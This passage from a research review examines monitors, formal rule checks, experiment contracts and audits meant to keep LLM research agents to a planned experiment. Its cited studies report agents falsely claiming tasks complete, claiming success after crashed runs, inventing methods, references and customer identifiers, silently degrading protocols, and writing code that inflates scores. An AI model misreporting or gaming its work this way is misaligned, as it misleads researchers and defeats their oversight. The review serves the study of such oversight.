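Blocking with a warning raised compliance in five of the seven models, but it raised accuracy by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B gained 40 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 23, while the other five models lost accuracy, including all three that had been right more than 80 percent of the time. Elkoussy and Perez's accuracy figures don't support their claim that this setting helps most models on both measures.

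Ending the run after repeated violations lowered accuracy for every model, by an average of 13 points. The paper calls this the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in its results the setting was worst for three models on compliance and five on accuracy. An agent often needs several attempts to return to the plan, and it can't keep trying once the run ends.

After a warning, the models repeated the blocked call at most about 4 percent of the time for any type of rule, but what they did instead caused problems. Under block and warn, Gemma-4-26B made about ten extra calls per run, and its answers were slightly worse than before.

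### Right order and right answer

Without enforcement, every model scored lowest on overall order. The models passed 11 to 69 percent of these checks, compared with 65 to 100 percent for branching and 74 to 100 percent for arguments stated in the task. They usually chose the right tools and gave them the right inputs, but often called them in the wrong order.

Following the procedure often didn't matter for getting the right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15 percent of the overall-order checks and still answered 94 percent of the tasks correctly. Qwen3-Next-80B had a much higher compliance score, 0.87, but got only 43 percent right. Across all combinations of model and procedure, the correlation between compliance and accuracy was 0.60.

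Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure requires them one by one. The arithmetic tools have no memory, so a call with the same input returns the same result whenever the agent makes it. With warnings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate on overall order rose from 15 to 66 percent, while its accuracy fell from 94 to 71 percent. The monitor's warnings may have made the model switch from a method that worked to one it handled less well.

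This is a reason to write order rules only where the order affects the result, as it does in the held-out rule.

### Training as an alternative

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 short tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and training strengthened the behaviour in the attempts with higher rewards. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to a correct trace.

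On the full benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash without enforcement. Its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Accuracy also rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent on two kinds of procedure absent from the training tasks, and from 23.1 to 61.5 percent when the tools had unfamiliar names, so the model had learned more than a few fixed sequences.

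These gains are larger and more consistent than the gains from blocking, but they come from one small model that started out very weak. The reward also included correct answers and correct traces, and no run left out the compliance part, so it's unclear how much the rules contributed. Procedures that combine nested loops with branches stayed at zero. A trained model still breaks rules, so training is a poor substitute for a monitor when a single violation would spoil the experiment.

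### Software or a second model as the checker

The checks described so far use ordinary software. A developer could instead ask a language model to judge each call, which avoids writing formal rules. When the rule is precise, most of the evidence favours software.

In Nguyen's VerAct, a language model proposes each action and a symbolic program checks it against constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and required earlier steps. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, this approach succeeded without any violations 80.1 percent of the time, while guardrails based on code generation succeeded 15.4 percent of the time. Having language models check their own actions instead cut performance by 41 percent. Confusion about time caused 62.9 percent of the errors in those checks, and arithmetic caused 33.5 percent. Ordinary software hardly ever gets either wrong, so symbolic checks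 are especially well suited to constraints that involve time or arithmetic.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compared both kinds of checker on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. Their system, Agent-C, uses an automated solver to test whether a proposed call would make the trace break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. DynaGuard, the model-based alternative, has a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads the policy in English. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-32B on 115 shop tasks:

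| Checker | Runs without violations | Tasks completed without violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard (model) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec (formal rules) | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C (formal rules and solver) | 100% | 53.3% |

The judge prevented many violations but also more than halved the number of tasks that the agent completed properly. It also missed some obvious violations. When a customer wanted to return a camera, for example, DynaGuard let the agent open the order before the agent had checked who the customer was. A stronger judge might do better. Agent-C's perfect score, like SOTERIA's, measures conformance to its own rules.

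Agent-C's advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. On airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec completed 38.7 percent of tasks without violations, compared with 35.8 percent for Agent-C. On the shop tasks, Agent-C raised the rate from 76.5 to 80.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0 to 73.6 percent for GPT-5.

Agent-C succeeds partly because of how it repairs violations. With open models, it can back up to the faulty part of a call, such as one argument, and have the model rewrite only that part. When Kamath and colleagues switched this off for Qwen3-8B and instead prompted the model again after a rejection, the share of shop tasks completed fell from 42.1 to 36.5 percent. Both versions used the same rules and conformed to them perfectly.

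### Can a model reviewer still help?

A separate reviewer seems to work better than self-checking. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had one model review another's tool calls before the calls ran. On a benchmark of single function calls, their best reviewer corrected 36.8 percent of GPT-4o's wrong responses and turned 11.7 percent of its right ones wrong.

That is about three to one in the reviewer's favour, but the agent's starting accuracy matters more than the ratio. If an agent is right 90 percent of the time, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

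$$0.10 \times 36.8 - 0.90 \times 11.7 \approx -6.9$$

At those rates, a reviewer helps only if the agent is right less than about 76 percent of the time. GPT-4o was already right about 90 percent of the time on this benchmark, yet its accuracy still rose slightly, so the two rates probably come from a different mix of cases.

A reviewer raised average success from 48.7 to 55.8 percent on the longer conversations of τ²-bench. The whole gain came from telecom support, where success rose from 41.2 to 64.0 percent. Success on airline and shop tasks fell slightly. Dantas and colleagues cite a stronger result for a model that reviewed plans, which reached up to 90 percent recall with no false alarms, but they warn that a model reviewing its own unsafe plan can justify it.

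Small models make poor use of a verifier. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, using the same model to plan, act and verify. In one setting, the verifier intercepted 94 percent of the rule-breaking calls. Yet no version completed more than about 5 percent of its tasks without a violation, and the added steps multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

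Many of the violations were invented arguments. When one customer didn't want to give personal details, an agent without a verifier looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Sah and colleagues suggest that software reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned, but they didn't test this. A research agent's monitor could do the same with dataset names and sample numbers, which would stop one kind of hallucinated step before it affected the experiment.

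### When blocking makes the agent more successful

Some tools refuse forbidden requests, while others carry out any request with valid arguments. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied airline tools of the second kind. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels a reservation even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, 78 percent of the failures left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message.

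Four small programs, or gates, checked proposed changes against the database before they happened. Success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a larger repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. On tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in a test that was run only once. The gates didn't help on shop tasks, where the tools already block most forbidden changes.

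Most research tools don't block this kind of misuse. A training script raises no error when it reads the held-out file or uses a tenth of the data, so a monitor can catch problems that the tool doesn't. But it can't supply a better next step. On one airline task, the same check kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

Gates can also block legitimate calls. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, of which 40 were legitimate, and success improved slightly when Reddy and colleagues removed it. Rules that seem equally sensible can therefore have opposite effects, so a developer has to examine what each one blocks.

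False alarms matter even more in long runs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker for shell commands, which research agents use to run scripts and move files. The checker caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands but flagged 10 percent of valid ones. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, they would interrupt 88 percent of 20-step runs that contain no errors.

All of those false alarms came from the check on command options, which relies on incomplete help texts. The checks on syntax and on whether the program exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. It would make sense to block commands that fail either of these two checks and only warn about commands that fail the options check.

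### Blocking midway through a procedure

Blocking a call can cause harm. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book a different one, and the monitor then blocks the booking because the customer hasn't confirmed the price. The customer is left without a flight, even though no rule has been broken. In a laboratory, if a monitor blocks a call because of a missing log entry while a sample is heating, the sample could spoil before the agent works out what to do.

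Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge this problem, but their experiment couldn't measure it because their arithmetic tools change nothing outside the run. They argue that the right response to a violation depends on the task and might be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call in a person. *RefineAct* (Batole, 2026) describes a system with some of these options. It lets an action proceed, asks the user to confirm it, or blocks it with advice on how to correct it. On 144 tasks, the system cut the failure rate from 77 to 39 percent and raised the quality of completed work from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 3.

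A simpler precaution is to check the requirements of the whole sequence before its first irreversible step. The airline agent would need the customer's confirmation and an available seat before it could cancel the old flight. Checking the plan in advance can reveal a path on which the agent cancels before it has met the conditions for booking. The monitor should always allow calls that make things safe, such as switching off a heater.

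Developers also have to decide what happens if the monitor crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the call through, which avoids needless interruptions. For the held-out file, blocking the call is better, even though reading a file looks harmless, because the agent can't unsee the test data and there may be no other data to test on.

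## Do contracts and audits keep research agents to the planned experiment?

Contracts and audits reveal many of the ways research agents depart from a planned experiment, but so far they haven't reliably prevented those departures. In the most detailed test, agents worked from an experiment contract and faced three kinds of check, but 17 of 30 runs contained what the researchers call a methodological hallucination. Audits have done better with citations and reported scores, which software can trace to a database or a log.

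### An experiment contract at work

Yu and colleagues built ABE-Ralph, a system in which an agent reproduces the experiments of a published machine-learning paper. Every run starts from an experiment contract that lists the data, baselines, metrics and budget, as well as the paper's main claims, the results that would count as failure, and risks such as a shortage of GPU memory. GPT-4.1 wrote the example contract that Yu and colleagues published, so any mistake it made in reading the original paper became a requirement for the agent.

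The agent then goes through eight steps:

1. Read the contract and extract the goals, limits and metrics.
2. Find the real dataset, without creating artificial data as a substitute.
3. Find existing code for the method, preferably the official version.
4. Write a blueprint of the model and the program.
5. Test the program on 5 to 10 samples.
6. Run the full experiment and save the results in a file.
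7. Compare the results with the contract and write a report.
8. Save reusable code for later projects.

A program starts each step in order and stops any step that takes too long, so this is an executed plan. The agent still decides how to carry out each step. After writing the report, it can revise its code and rerun the experiment, up to three times in the published example.

### Numbers, logic and code

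ABE-Ralph's numerical check compares the new results with those in the original paper. Let $m_t$ be the reproduced score of the paper's method and $m_b$ the reproduced score of the baseline, with asterisks for the original values. The check requires

$$\operatorname{sign}(m_t - m_b) = \operatorname{sign}(m_t^* - m_b^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|m_t - m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|} \le \epsilon$$

If the method beat the baseline in the original paper, it must also beat it in the reproduction, and its score must be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original score. Suppose a retrieval method originally found the right document 78 percent of the time and beat keyword search, and the tolerance is 5 percent. A reproduction that scores 75 percent passes if keyword search scores 60 percent, but fails if keyword search scores 77 percent.

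In the semantic check, a language model judges whether the code, logs and results fit the paper's claims. The structural check looks in the code for the components that the contract requires. In the WM-1 project, implementation drift removed the tree search. A structural check could have caught this change if a contract had listed the tree search as a required component.

The published pseudocode is less strict than this description. Its numerical check only confirms that the results file has entries for the right dataset and method, and the final verdict doesn't depend on whether this check passes. Its structural check searches the main program for the components named in the contract, but the example contract doesn't name any. The language model therefore does most of the checking, and in the pseudocode it reads the agent's report, not the raw logs.

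### Five kinds of methodological hallucination

Yu and colleagues ran ABE-Ralph on 30 well-known machine-learning methods. It executed the experiments robustly in 93 percent of cases, but only 13 runs (43 percent) passed all three checks without a shortcut. The other 17 had at least one of these problems:

| Kind | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Method integrity collapse:** the agent leaves out or replaces an essential part of the method or comparison | 5 | The agent queued the simpler image models that SimCLR was supposed to beat, but never ran them |
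| **Silent protocol degradation:** the agent changes the set-up to get around a technical problem | 6 | The agent trained the summarisation model PEGASUS from scratch instead of loading the pretrained version |
| **Scale-driven conclusion inversion:** the experiment is so small that it reverses the paper's conclusion | 4 | Without large-scale pretraining, the Vision Transformer lost to the older image models that it had originally beaten |
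| **Quantitative key mismatch:** the results have names that the checking software doesn't recognise | 2 | The results file for GraphSAGE used "acc" in one place and "accuracy" in another |
| **Incomplete execution:** the agent stops before it has run everything | 16 | The agent finished 4 of 12 planned conditions for the image generator DDIM, with a single random seed |

These problems occurred in ABE-Ralph's runs despite the contract and the enforced order of steps. Yu and colleagues give no comparable count for other systems, so it is unclear whether the contract made such problems rarer.

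Incomplete execution affected 16 of the 17 flawed runs, largely because the experiments ran out of memory or time. It was the only problem in four runs. The more worrying labels, method collapse and protocol degradation, together cover 11 of the 30 runs. In the run on PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, all nine experiments with simulated robots crashed. The agent still claimed success at continuous control in its report, based only on CartPole, a simple balancing task that doesn't involve continuous control.

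Some of the other problems are hardly hallucinations. An inconsistent name in a results file is a formatting error, and a reversed conclusion can result from the contract itself. The example contract specifies a reduced-scale reproduction on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory. An agent could follow such a contract exactly and still contradict the original paper, because some methods outperform alternatives only after training on a lot of data.

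The labels are also rough. ABE-Ralph assigns them partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "never started". One of the five runs was labeled a method collapse because training was unstable and the expected improvement didn't appear, which can happen in an honest experiment. Yu and colleagues use the document-retrieval run as their main example of a naming error, but their appendix lists that run as clean.

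### How much the workflow and checks added

Yu and colleagues compared ABE-Ralph with four other systems on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines code layout (20 percent), code reliability (25 percent), rigour of the evaluation (25 percent) and completeness of the work (30 percent).

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| ABE-Ralph | 58.8 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 51.0 |
| Claw-AI-Lab, which uses fixed templates | 39.9 |
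| Autonomous Research Catalyst, which follows a static recipe | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o with no surrounding system | 30.8 |

All the other systems received the contents of the contract in their prompts, so the comparison tests how much a workflow and checks add to the contract's text, not whether having a contract helps. Compared with Claude Code, they added 7.8 points. More than half of that came from completeness, where ABE-Ralph scored 46 and every other system scored below 32. ABE-Ralph also scored 90 for alignment with the original method, compared with 78 for Claude Code, but that score isn't part of the total.

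The static recipe did barely better than GPT-4o alone. Both had reliability scores near zero because neither could respond to errors such as a missing software package. A fixed sequence of steps seems to help little if the agent cannot repair a step that fails. The gap between ABE-Ralph and GPT-4o is harder to interpret because ABE-Ralph's steps call Claude, so part of the gap may come from using a different model.

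In another experiment, removing the semantic check lowered the overall score by 5.5 points and made the results much more variable. Removing the structural check lowered it by 1.6 points, and removing the numerical check lowered it by 0.7. This suggests that judging whether an experiment makes sense is more useful than comparing its numbers, which an agent can get right by taking a shortcut.

That conclusion is tentative. The full system scored 44.2 in this experiment but 58.8 in the ranking, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They removed the checks by deleting instructions from the agent's prompts. For the structural check, this meant skipping the search for existing code, so the 1.6 points may reflect the value of having that code. And because they report only overall scores for this experiment, we can't tell how many methodological hallucinations each check prevented.

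### Proof that a task is finished

Since unfinished work was the most common problem, a simpler rule might help, which is that the agent can't report a task as complete until software has found the evidence. Chen (2025) tested this rule in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* with two gates. Before a task runs, an approval gate checks that its contract names a run identifier, measurable criteria and the files to produce, with no placeholders. Afterwards, a verification gate queries MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments, to confirm that the run finished and the files exist.

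Chen gave eight small tasks, such as training an image model, to three versions of the system, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By Chen's count, the version with no gates falsely claimed completion eight times, the version with only the verification gate did so twice, and the version with both gates never did. The version with no gates took 24 minutes in total, and the version with both took 26.

The version without gates didn't have to log its work in MLflow, so some of its eight "false" claims may describe work that it did but never logged. With only the verification gate, two false claims remained, but the gate rejected both, one for missing metrics and the other for missing files. Adding the approval gate saved the time spent on two runs that were bound to fail.

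The approval gate blocked a chart-export task because the contract contained placeholders, even though the version with only the verification gate had completed that task and passed the check.

Each version attempted each task once, and eight runs per version can't establish an error rate. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a log entry either exists or doesn't, but an agent may create the entry in one run and omit it in the next. The result still supports checking that the file exists as a precaution, since the check takes almost no time and doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

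### Tracing every claim to its evidence

A file can exist without supporting what the paper claims about it. Google's Chain-of-Evidence framework therefore requires a recorded link between each claim and its source. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to citations, numbers, descriptions of methods, and conclusions.

The research agent ScientistOne first writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score file or a retrieved paper. Ordinary software checks the tags, and a language model checks for exaggeration and contradictions. After the agent turns the outline into prose, a further check compares each claim with its source again, because rewording can introduce errors.

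Meng and colleagues then audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems. The systems all used Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on the same five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions. The researchers reran each paper's code to see whether it reproduced the reported score, looked for code that broke the task's rules, and searched academic databases for each reference. They also used language models to compare the method described in the paper with the code.

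| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

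The score column leaves out one problem whose results depend on the hardware. Meng and colleagues also advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the other systems on rule-breaking or method descriptions, because it was built for training neural networks and adapting it to these problems caused many of the failures.

AutoResearchClaw's results bear most directly on fixed plans. It works through 23 stages in a set order, yet it had the worst match between method and code. The stages that write the paper have no access to the solver's logic, so the agent invents a method to go with the results. One of its papers presented a system called "STAR" with three techniques. The code used none of them, although the reported score was within 3 percent of the true one.

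AI Scientist-v2 made a different mistake in four of its seven score failures, reporting a number from a version of the code other than the selected one. For example, the selected program scored 22.79, but the paper gave 25.39, which came from an ablation. A simple grounding rule would miss this because 25.39 did appear in a tool result, so the rule also has to require that the number come from the right run.

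ScientistOne's tags tie numbers to particular log lines. Its papers contained 639 numerical claims, and 98 percent of them matched the cited line to within 5 percent. Most of the mismatches were false alarms, such as "80GB" in the name of a GPU. ScientistOne also had no invented references, but that result probably depends less on the tags, because AI Scientist-v2 had none either and both systems retrieve their references from a database.

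The audit favours ScientistOne somewhat, since Meng and colleagues designed the system around the properties they measured. It also missed at least one problem in ScientistOne's own work, a program that rearranged columns of data to inflate the score in a way the scoring software couldn't detect. Only one of five language-model judges flagged the program, so it doesn't count as a violation in the table. People confirmed the invented references, score mismatches and violations that the audit flagged, but didn't systematically search for ones it missed.

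The one ScientistOne paper that didn't match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement of the system under a later name, lists "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" among the inflated descriptions produced by other systems, although the original paper on ScientistOne attributes the example to ScientistOne itself.

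All five problems come with a fixed scoring program, so the planned experiment amounts to getting the best score within the rules. In open-ended research, the agent also has to choose the metric and the baselines. Missing comparisons with published methods were among an automated reviewer's most frequent complaints about the 75 papers, and none of the audit's four checks would detect them.

### Claim drift

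A research agent may revise its idea several times, and its final paper has to describe the version it tested. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim the agent presents as supported and the source, code or experiment behind it. A documented revision doesn't count as drift if the agent's claims match it.

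The XCIENTIST system stores passages, methods and results from about 50,000 papers and breaks each new idea into components. A contract sets out what each stage must produce, and separate validators inspect the files before the next stage begins. The contracts also call for an experiment with each component switched off, so that the agent can't credit a component without testing it.

These contracts didn't keep every version to the plan. In a project on traffic forecasting, the agent was supposed to add a correction to an existing model called Graph WaveNet. The first version replaced the model instead, and the average error rose from 1.59 to 1.72. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the correction, which eventually lowered the error to 1.56. In a project on memory for AI agents, the new system answered questions better than its baseline while using 64 percent fewer tokens.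 But matched tests weren't available for every component, so the final claim attributes the gains only to the system as a whole. The contract made it obvious that tests were missing but didn't get them done.

In *EviGraph*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) propose repairing such gaps with a system that links problems, hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims in a graph. When the system finds a weak link, it goes back to the earliest weak point and redoes everything that depends on that point.

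Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other systems on the same three topics. A language model extracted each system's main claims and compared them with the saved records. The claim drift rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{D + U}{N}$$

where $D$ is the number of confirmed mismatches, $U$ is the number of claims that the records were too incomplete to settle, and $N$ is the total number of claims. The table adds up the three topics:

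| What has to match | XCIENTIST: mismatched, unverifiable, total | Rate | Other three systems: mismatched, unverifiable, total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea and its cited sources | 1, 12, 103 | 12.6% | 6, 34, 59 | 67.8% |
| The described method and the code that ran | 1, 7, 122 | 6.6% | 2, 86, 114 | 77.2% |
| The conclusion and the experiments | 1, 7, 137 | 5.8% | 6, 52, 171 | 33.9% |

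XCIENTIST also had the lowest rate on every topic and type of match, with rates from 3.6 to 16.7 percent.

"Drift rate" is a misleading name for this measure, because most of the claims it counts are unverifiable and may well be true. The match between method and code is the closest of the three to plan adherence, and the audit confirmed one mismatch of this kind for XCIENTIST and two for the other systems combined. Unverifiable claims account for about 93 percent of the overall gap between XCIENTIST and the others, so XCIENTIST's main demonstrated advantage is better record-keeping. In a typical case, the project folder contains the right code but no record that the reported run used it.

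A second review suggests that XCIENTIST may also make fewer errors. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable claims. Most were supported (22 of XCIENTIST's 26 and 113 of the other systems' 172), but 34 of the other systems' claims were mismatches, compared with one of XCIENTIST's. Adding these to the mismatches from the original audit gives 4 mismatches among XCIENTIST's 362 claims (1.1 percent) and 48 among the others' 344 (14.0 percent). These totals are only rough estimates because they combine two reviews of different thoroughness.

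Human reviewers then checked 20 selected claims and kept 14 of the automated labels. All six changes favoured XCIENTIST's competitors. In five cases the reviewers found missing logs or results that supported the claim, and in the sixth they used a less strict reading of the claim than the automated audit had used. The audit may therefore have underrated the competitors, though we can't estimate by how much from 20 selected claims.

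The reviewers also confirmed some of XCIENTIST's own mismatches. In a project on solving heat equations with neural networks, the agent claimed that one part of its model was essential because performance collapsed without it. But the agent had only skipped training that part and still included its output in the final answer, which could explain the collapse.

The study can't show what caused XCIENTIST's lower rates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the individual effects of the literature database, the components or the contracts. The audit also judged each system on its own claims, which differed in number and content. A fairer test of the contracts would be to run XCIENTIST several times with and without them and save the same records in both cases.

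### Planning for problems that nobody has mentioned

A contract covers only the problems its writer thought of. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, studied whether agents notice problems the contract doesn't cover. The agents prepare raw data for analysis, and the data contain traps such as unconverted units or conflicting sources. The benchmark scores whether an agent warns about these traps separately from whether it prepares the data correctly.

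One experiment compared Claude Haiku 4.5 in an ordinary loop with the same model in a loop called Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve. In the second loop, the model writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover before it starts work. A verification step then checks the answer and can send it back with corrections or refer it to a person.

With the new loop, Haiku's share of relevant warnings given rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. When the prompt didn't hint at the trap, the share of warnings rose from 0.57 to 0.74. Haiku with the new loop gave a slightly higher share of warnings than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in an ordinary loop (0.85).

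Chen and Arifuzzaman broke down the gain in task score, though not the gain in warnings:

| Source of the change in task score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Planning before the work | 57% |
| More tolerant reading of the answer's format | 48% |
| Retrying after a failed check | 6% |
| Tasks that got worse | −10% |

Planning helped far more than retrying, but almost half of the gain came from avoiding formatting errors. In 22 of 147 runs, the software rejected Haiku's answer in the ordinary loop only because it had an extra layer of formatting. An audit can easily mistake this kind of failure for bad research, as ABE-Ralph's did when it counted inconsistent names as hallucinations.

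The plan in this study was neither fixed nor formal, and the agent had instructions to override it when the data contradicted it. The results support thinking ahead about a task, but not locking the plan. They may also depend on the model, since two weaker models didn't improve. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made poor use of the plan, and GPT-4o mini ran out of context before it could submit a clean answer. Even Haiku did worse on some tasks because the agent broke a constraint that the plan had correctly named, and the verification step didn't catch the error.

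## Which errors do the checks miss?

Formal checks miss any error that their rules don't describe, and some of the most damaging research errors are hard to write rules for. An agent can follow an approved plan, pass every check and still report a false result, for instance because a tool returned the wrong data or the experiment never tested the hypothesis.

### How much coverage matters

With an error in 5 percent of steps and checks that repair 80 percent of errors, an agent completes 82 percent of 20-step runs, but only if every error breaks a rule. Suppose instead that only a share $c$ of errors breaks a rule, and that the checks catch and repair a share $d$ of those. The chance of completing 20 steps is then

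$$\bigl(1 - 0.05\,(1 - c\,d)\bigr)^{20}$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$, the error rate falls only to 3 percent per step, and the agent completes $0.97^{20} \approx 54$ percent of its runs.

Improving detection further would raise success only a little. If the checks caught every error that breaks a rule, success would rise to 60 percent. If the developer instead wrote enough new rules to cover three quarters of the errors, and the checks still caught 80 percent of those, success would rise to 67 percent.

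The checks also change the mix of remaining errors. In the 54 percent case, errors that break no rule account for 2.5 of the remaining 3 percentage points, or five errors in six. The one-half figure is an assumption, and the real share surely varies by project.

### Missing and mistranslated rules

The checks miss an error when nobody has written a rule against it. For example, none of the small experiment's three rules stops an agent from training both models on 1,000 records instead of 10,000.

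Checks can also miss errors when a rule names the wrong event. The held-out rule forbids the event `openHeldOut` before scoring. If the agent has no tool with that name and opens the held-out file with a general `read_file` tool, the forbidden event never occurs. The rule then holds for every trace, including one in which the agent trains on the test data.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures how often software makes such mistakes when it turns English requirements into temporal logic. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has requirements for a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. A translator has to get the logical structure right and match each phrase to an event in that setting. For example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`.

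When the researchers replaced the phrases with placeholders, leaving only the logical structure to translate, the best system, NL2TL, got 100 percent of the requirements right. On the complete task, it got 54 percent right for search and rescue, 60 percent for traffic lights and 46 percent for the warehouse.

Even these results may overstate how well the models did. They are almost identical to the paper's results on a weaker test, which a wrong formula can pass because it only has to accept one good trace and reject one bad one. In the warehouse, no model matched every phrase correctly in more than 13 percent of requirements.

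The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1 mini, so current models would probably do better. Newer translation systems also check their own output. For example, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes one with a verification filter and a repair module. In SOTERIA, people check the rules instead.

Testing the monitor on sample traces is an extra precaution that takes little effort. Before the small experiment starts, a developer could give the monitor a trace in which the agent reads the held-out file during training, and confirm that the monitor blocks the call. This test would expose a rule with the wrong tool name, but not a missing rule.

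### Wrong data from a working tool

A tool contract usually describes what a result should look like, and wrong data can match that description. Suppose the small experiment gets its 10,000 records from a public database, and the plan calls for human samples. The agent misnames the species filter, so the database ignores it and returns 10,000 records from several species. The row count is still right, and the same-inputs rule holds because both models get the same data. A proof in SOTERIA would also succeed, since it assumes that the tool contracts are accurate.

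In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which software queries a database. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Some ignored filters, which inflated counts by up to 691 times.

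Checks can miss an error in how a single value is written. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service returned a success code for every search. It found 28,417 results when the range was written as "51,200", but 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no range at all. It found none when the job title was written as "vice_president" instead of "vp".

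The fault may also lie in the code that connects an agent to a database. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 biology tools, and 77 of them arose in the database's API or in the connecting code. One search tool didn't distinguish a protein from its chemically modified form. The researchers looked for faults suggested by the tools' documentation and bug reports, so the count doesn't indicate how often tools fail in ordinary use.

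Agents are much worse at noticing plausible wrong values than error messages. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials and a plausible wrong value as one in 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing was wrong. Incomplete data may be especially risky. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), faults that returned partial data led to made-up answers in up to 38 percent of cases, while agents admitted failure when access was refused.

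Checks on the format of a result hardly help. Dip and colleagues tested contracts that software had learned from earlier correct responses, and these raised an alarm in 3.5 percent of runs with a fault and 6.2 percent of runs without one. Dip and colleagues therefore built SilentGuard, which sends extra queries and tests whether the answers fit together. For any two conditions $A$ and $B$, a correct database must satisfy

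$$N(A \wedge B) + N(A \wedge \neg B) = N(A)$$

where $N$ is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalogue contains 250 human samples, 100 of them from lungs. A database that ignores the tissue condition returns 250 for "human and lung" and 250 again for "human and not lung". These add up to 500, so the software knows that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

How the software responds to a failed test matters as much as the test itself. On a benchmark with deliberate faults, seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0 percent of faulty runs. Warning the models that the count had failed the test lowered this only to 70.1 percent. When the software withheld the count instead, wrong answers fell to 1.7 percent. For three frontier models from the GPT-5.6 family, withholding the count cut wrong answers from 70.2 to 0.5 percent.

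SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by making the agent report that it can't determine the count. It misses some faults because they leave the equation it checks true. On six new kinds of fault, the software without an agent cut wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 percent, but it also cut correct answers from 38.9 to 19.0 percent.

### Correct calls with ignored results

A monitor that only checks tool calls does not control what the agent does with the results. In the small experiment, for example, the scoring tool could return a lower score for the modified model than for the original. The agent could copy both scores into its report correctly and still conclude that the modification is an improvement. The run would pass because the calls are in the planned order and every number comes from a tool.

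*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested a simpler version of this problem. In 750 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, the tool returned a value that contradicted the one a model was likely to give without it. Soni recorded whether the model called the tool and whether its answer used the returned value. These are the results for six of the 19 models. The small remainder in each row is answers with invented details.

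| Model | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Used the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 86.3% |
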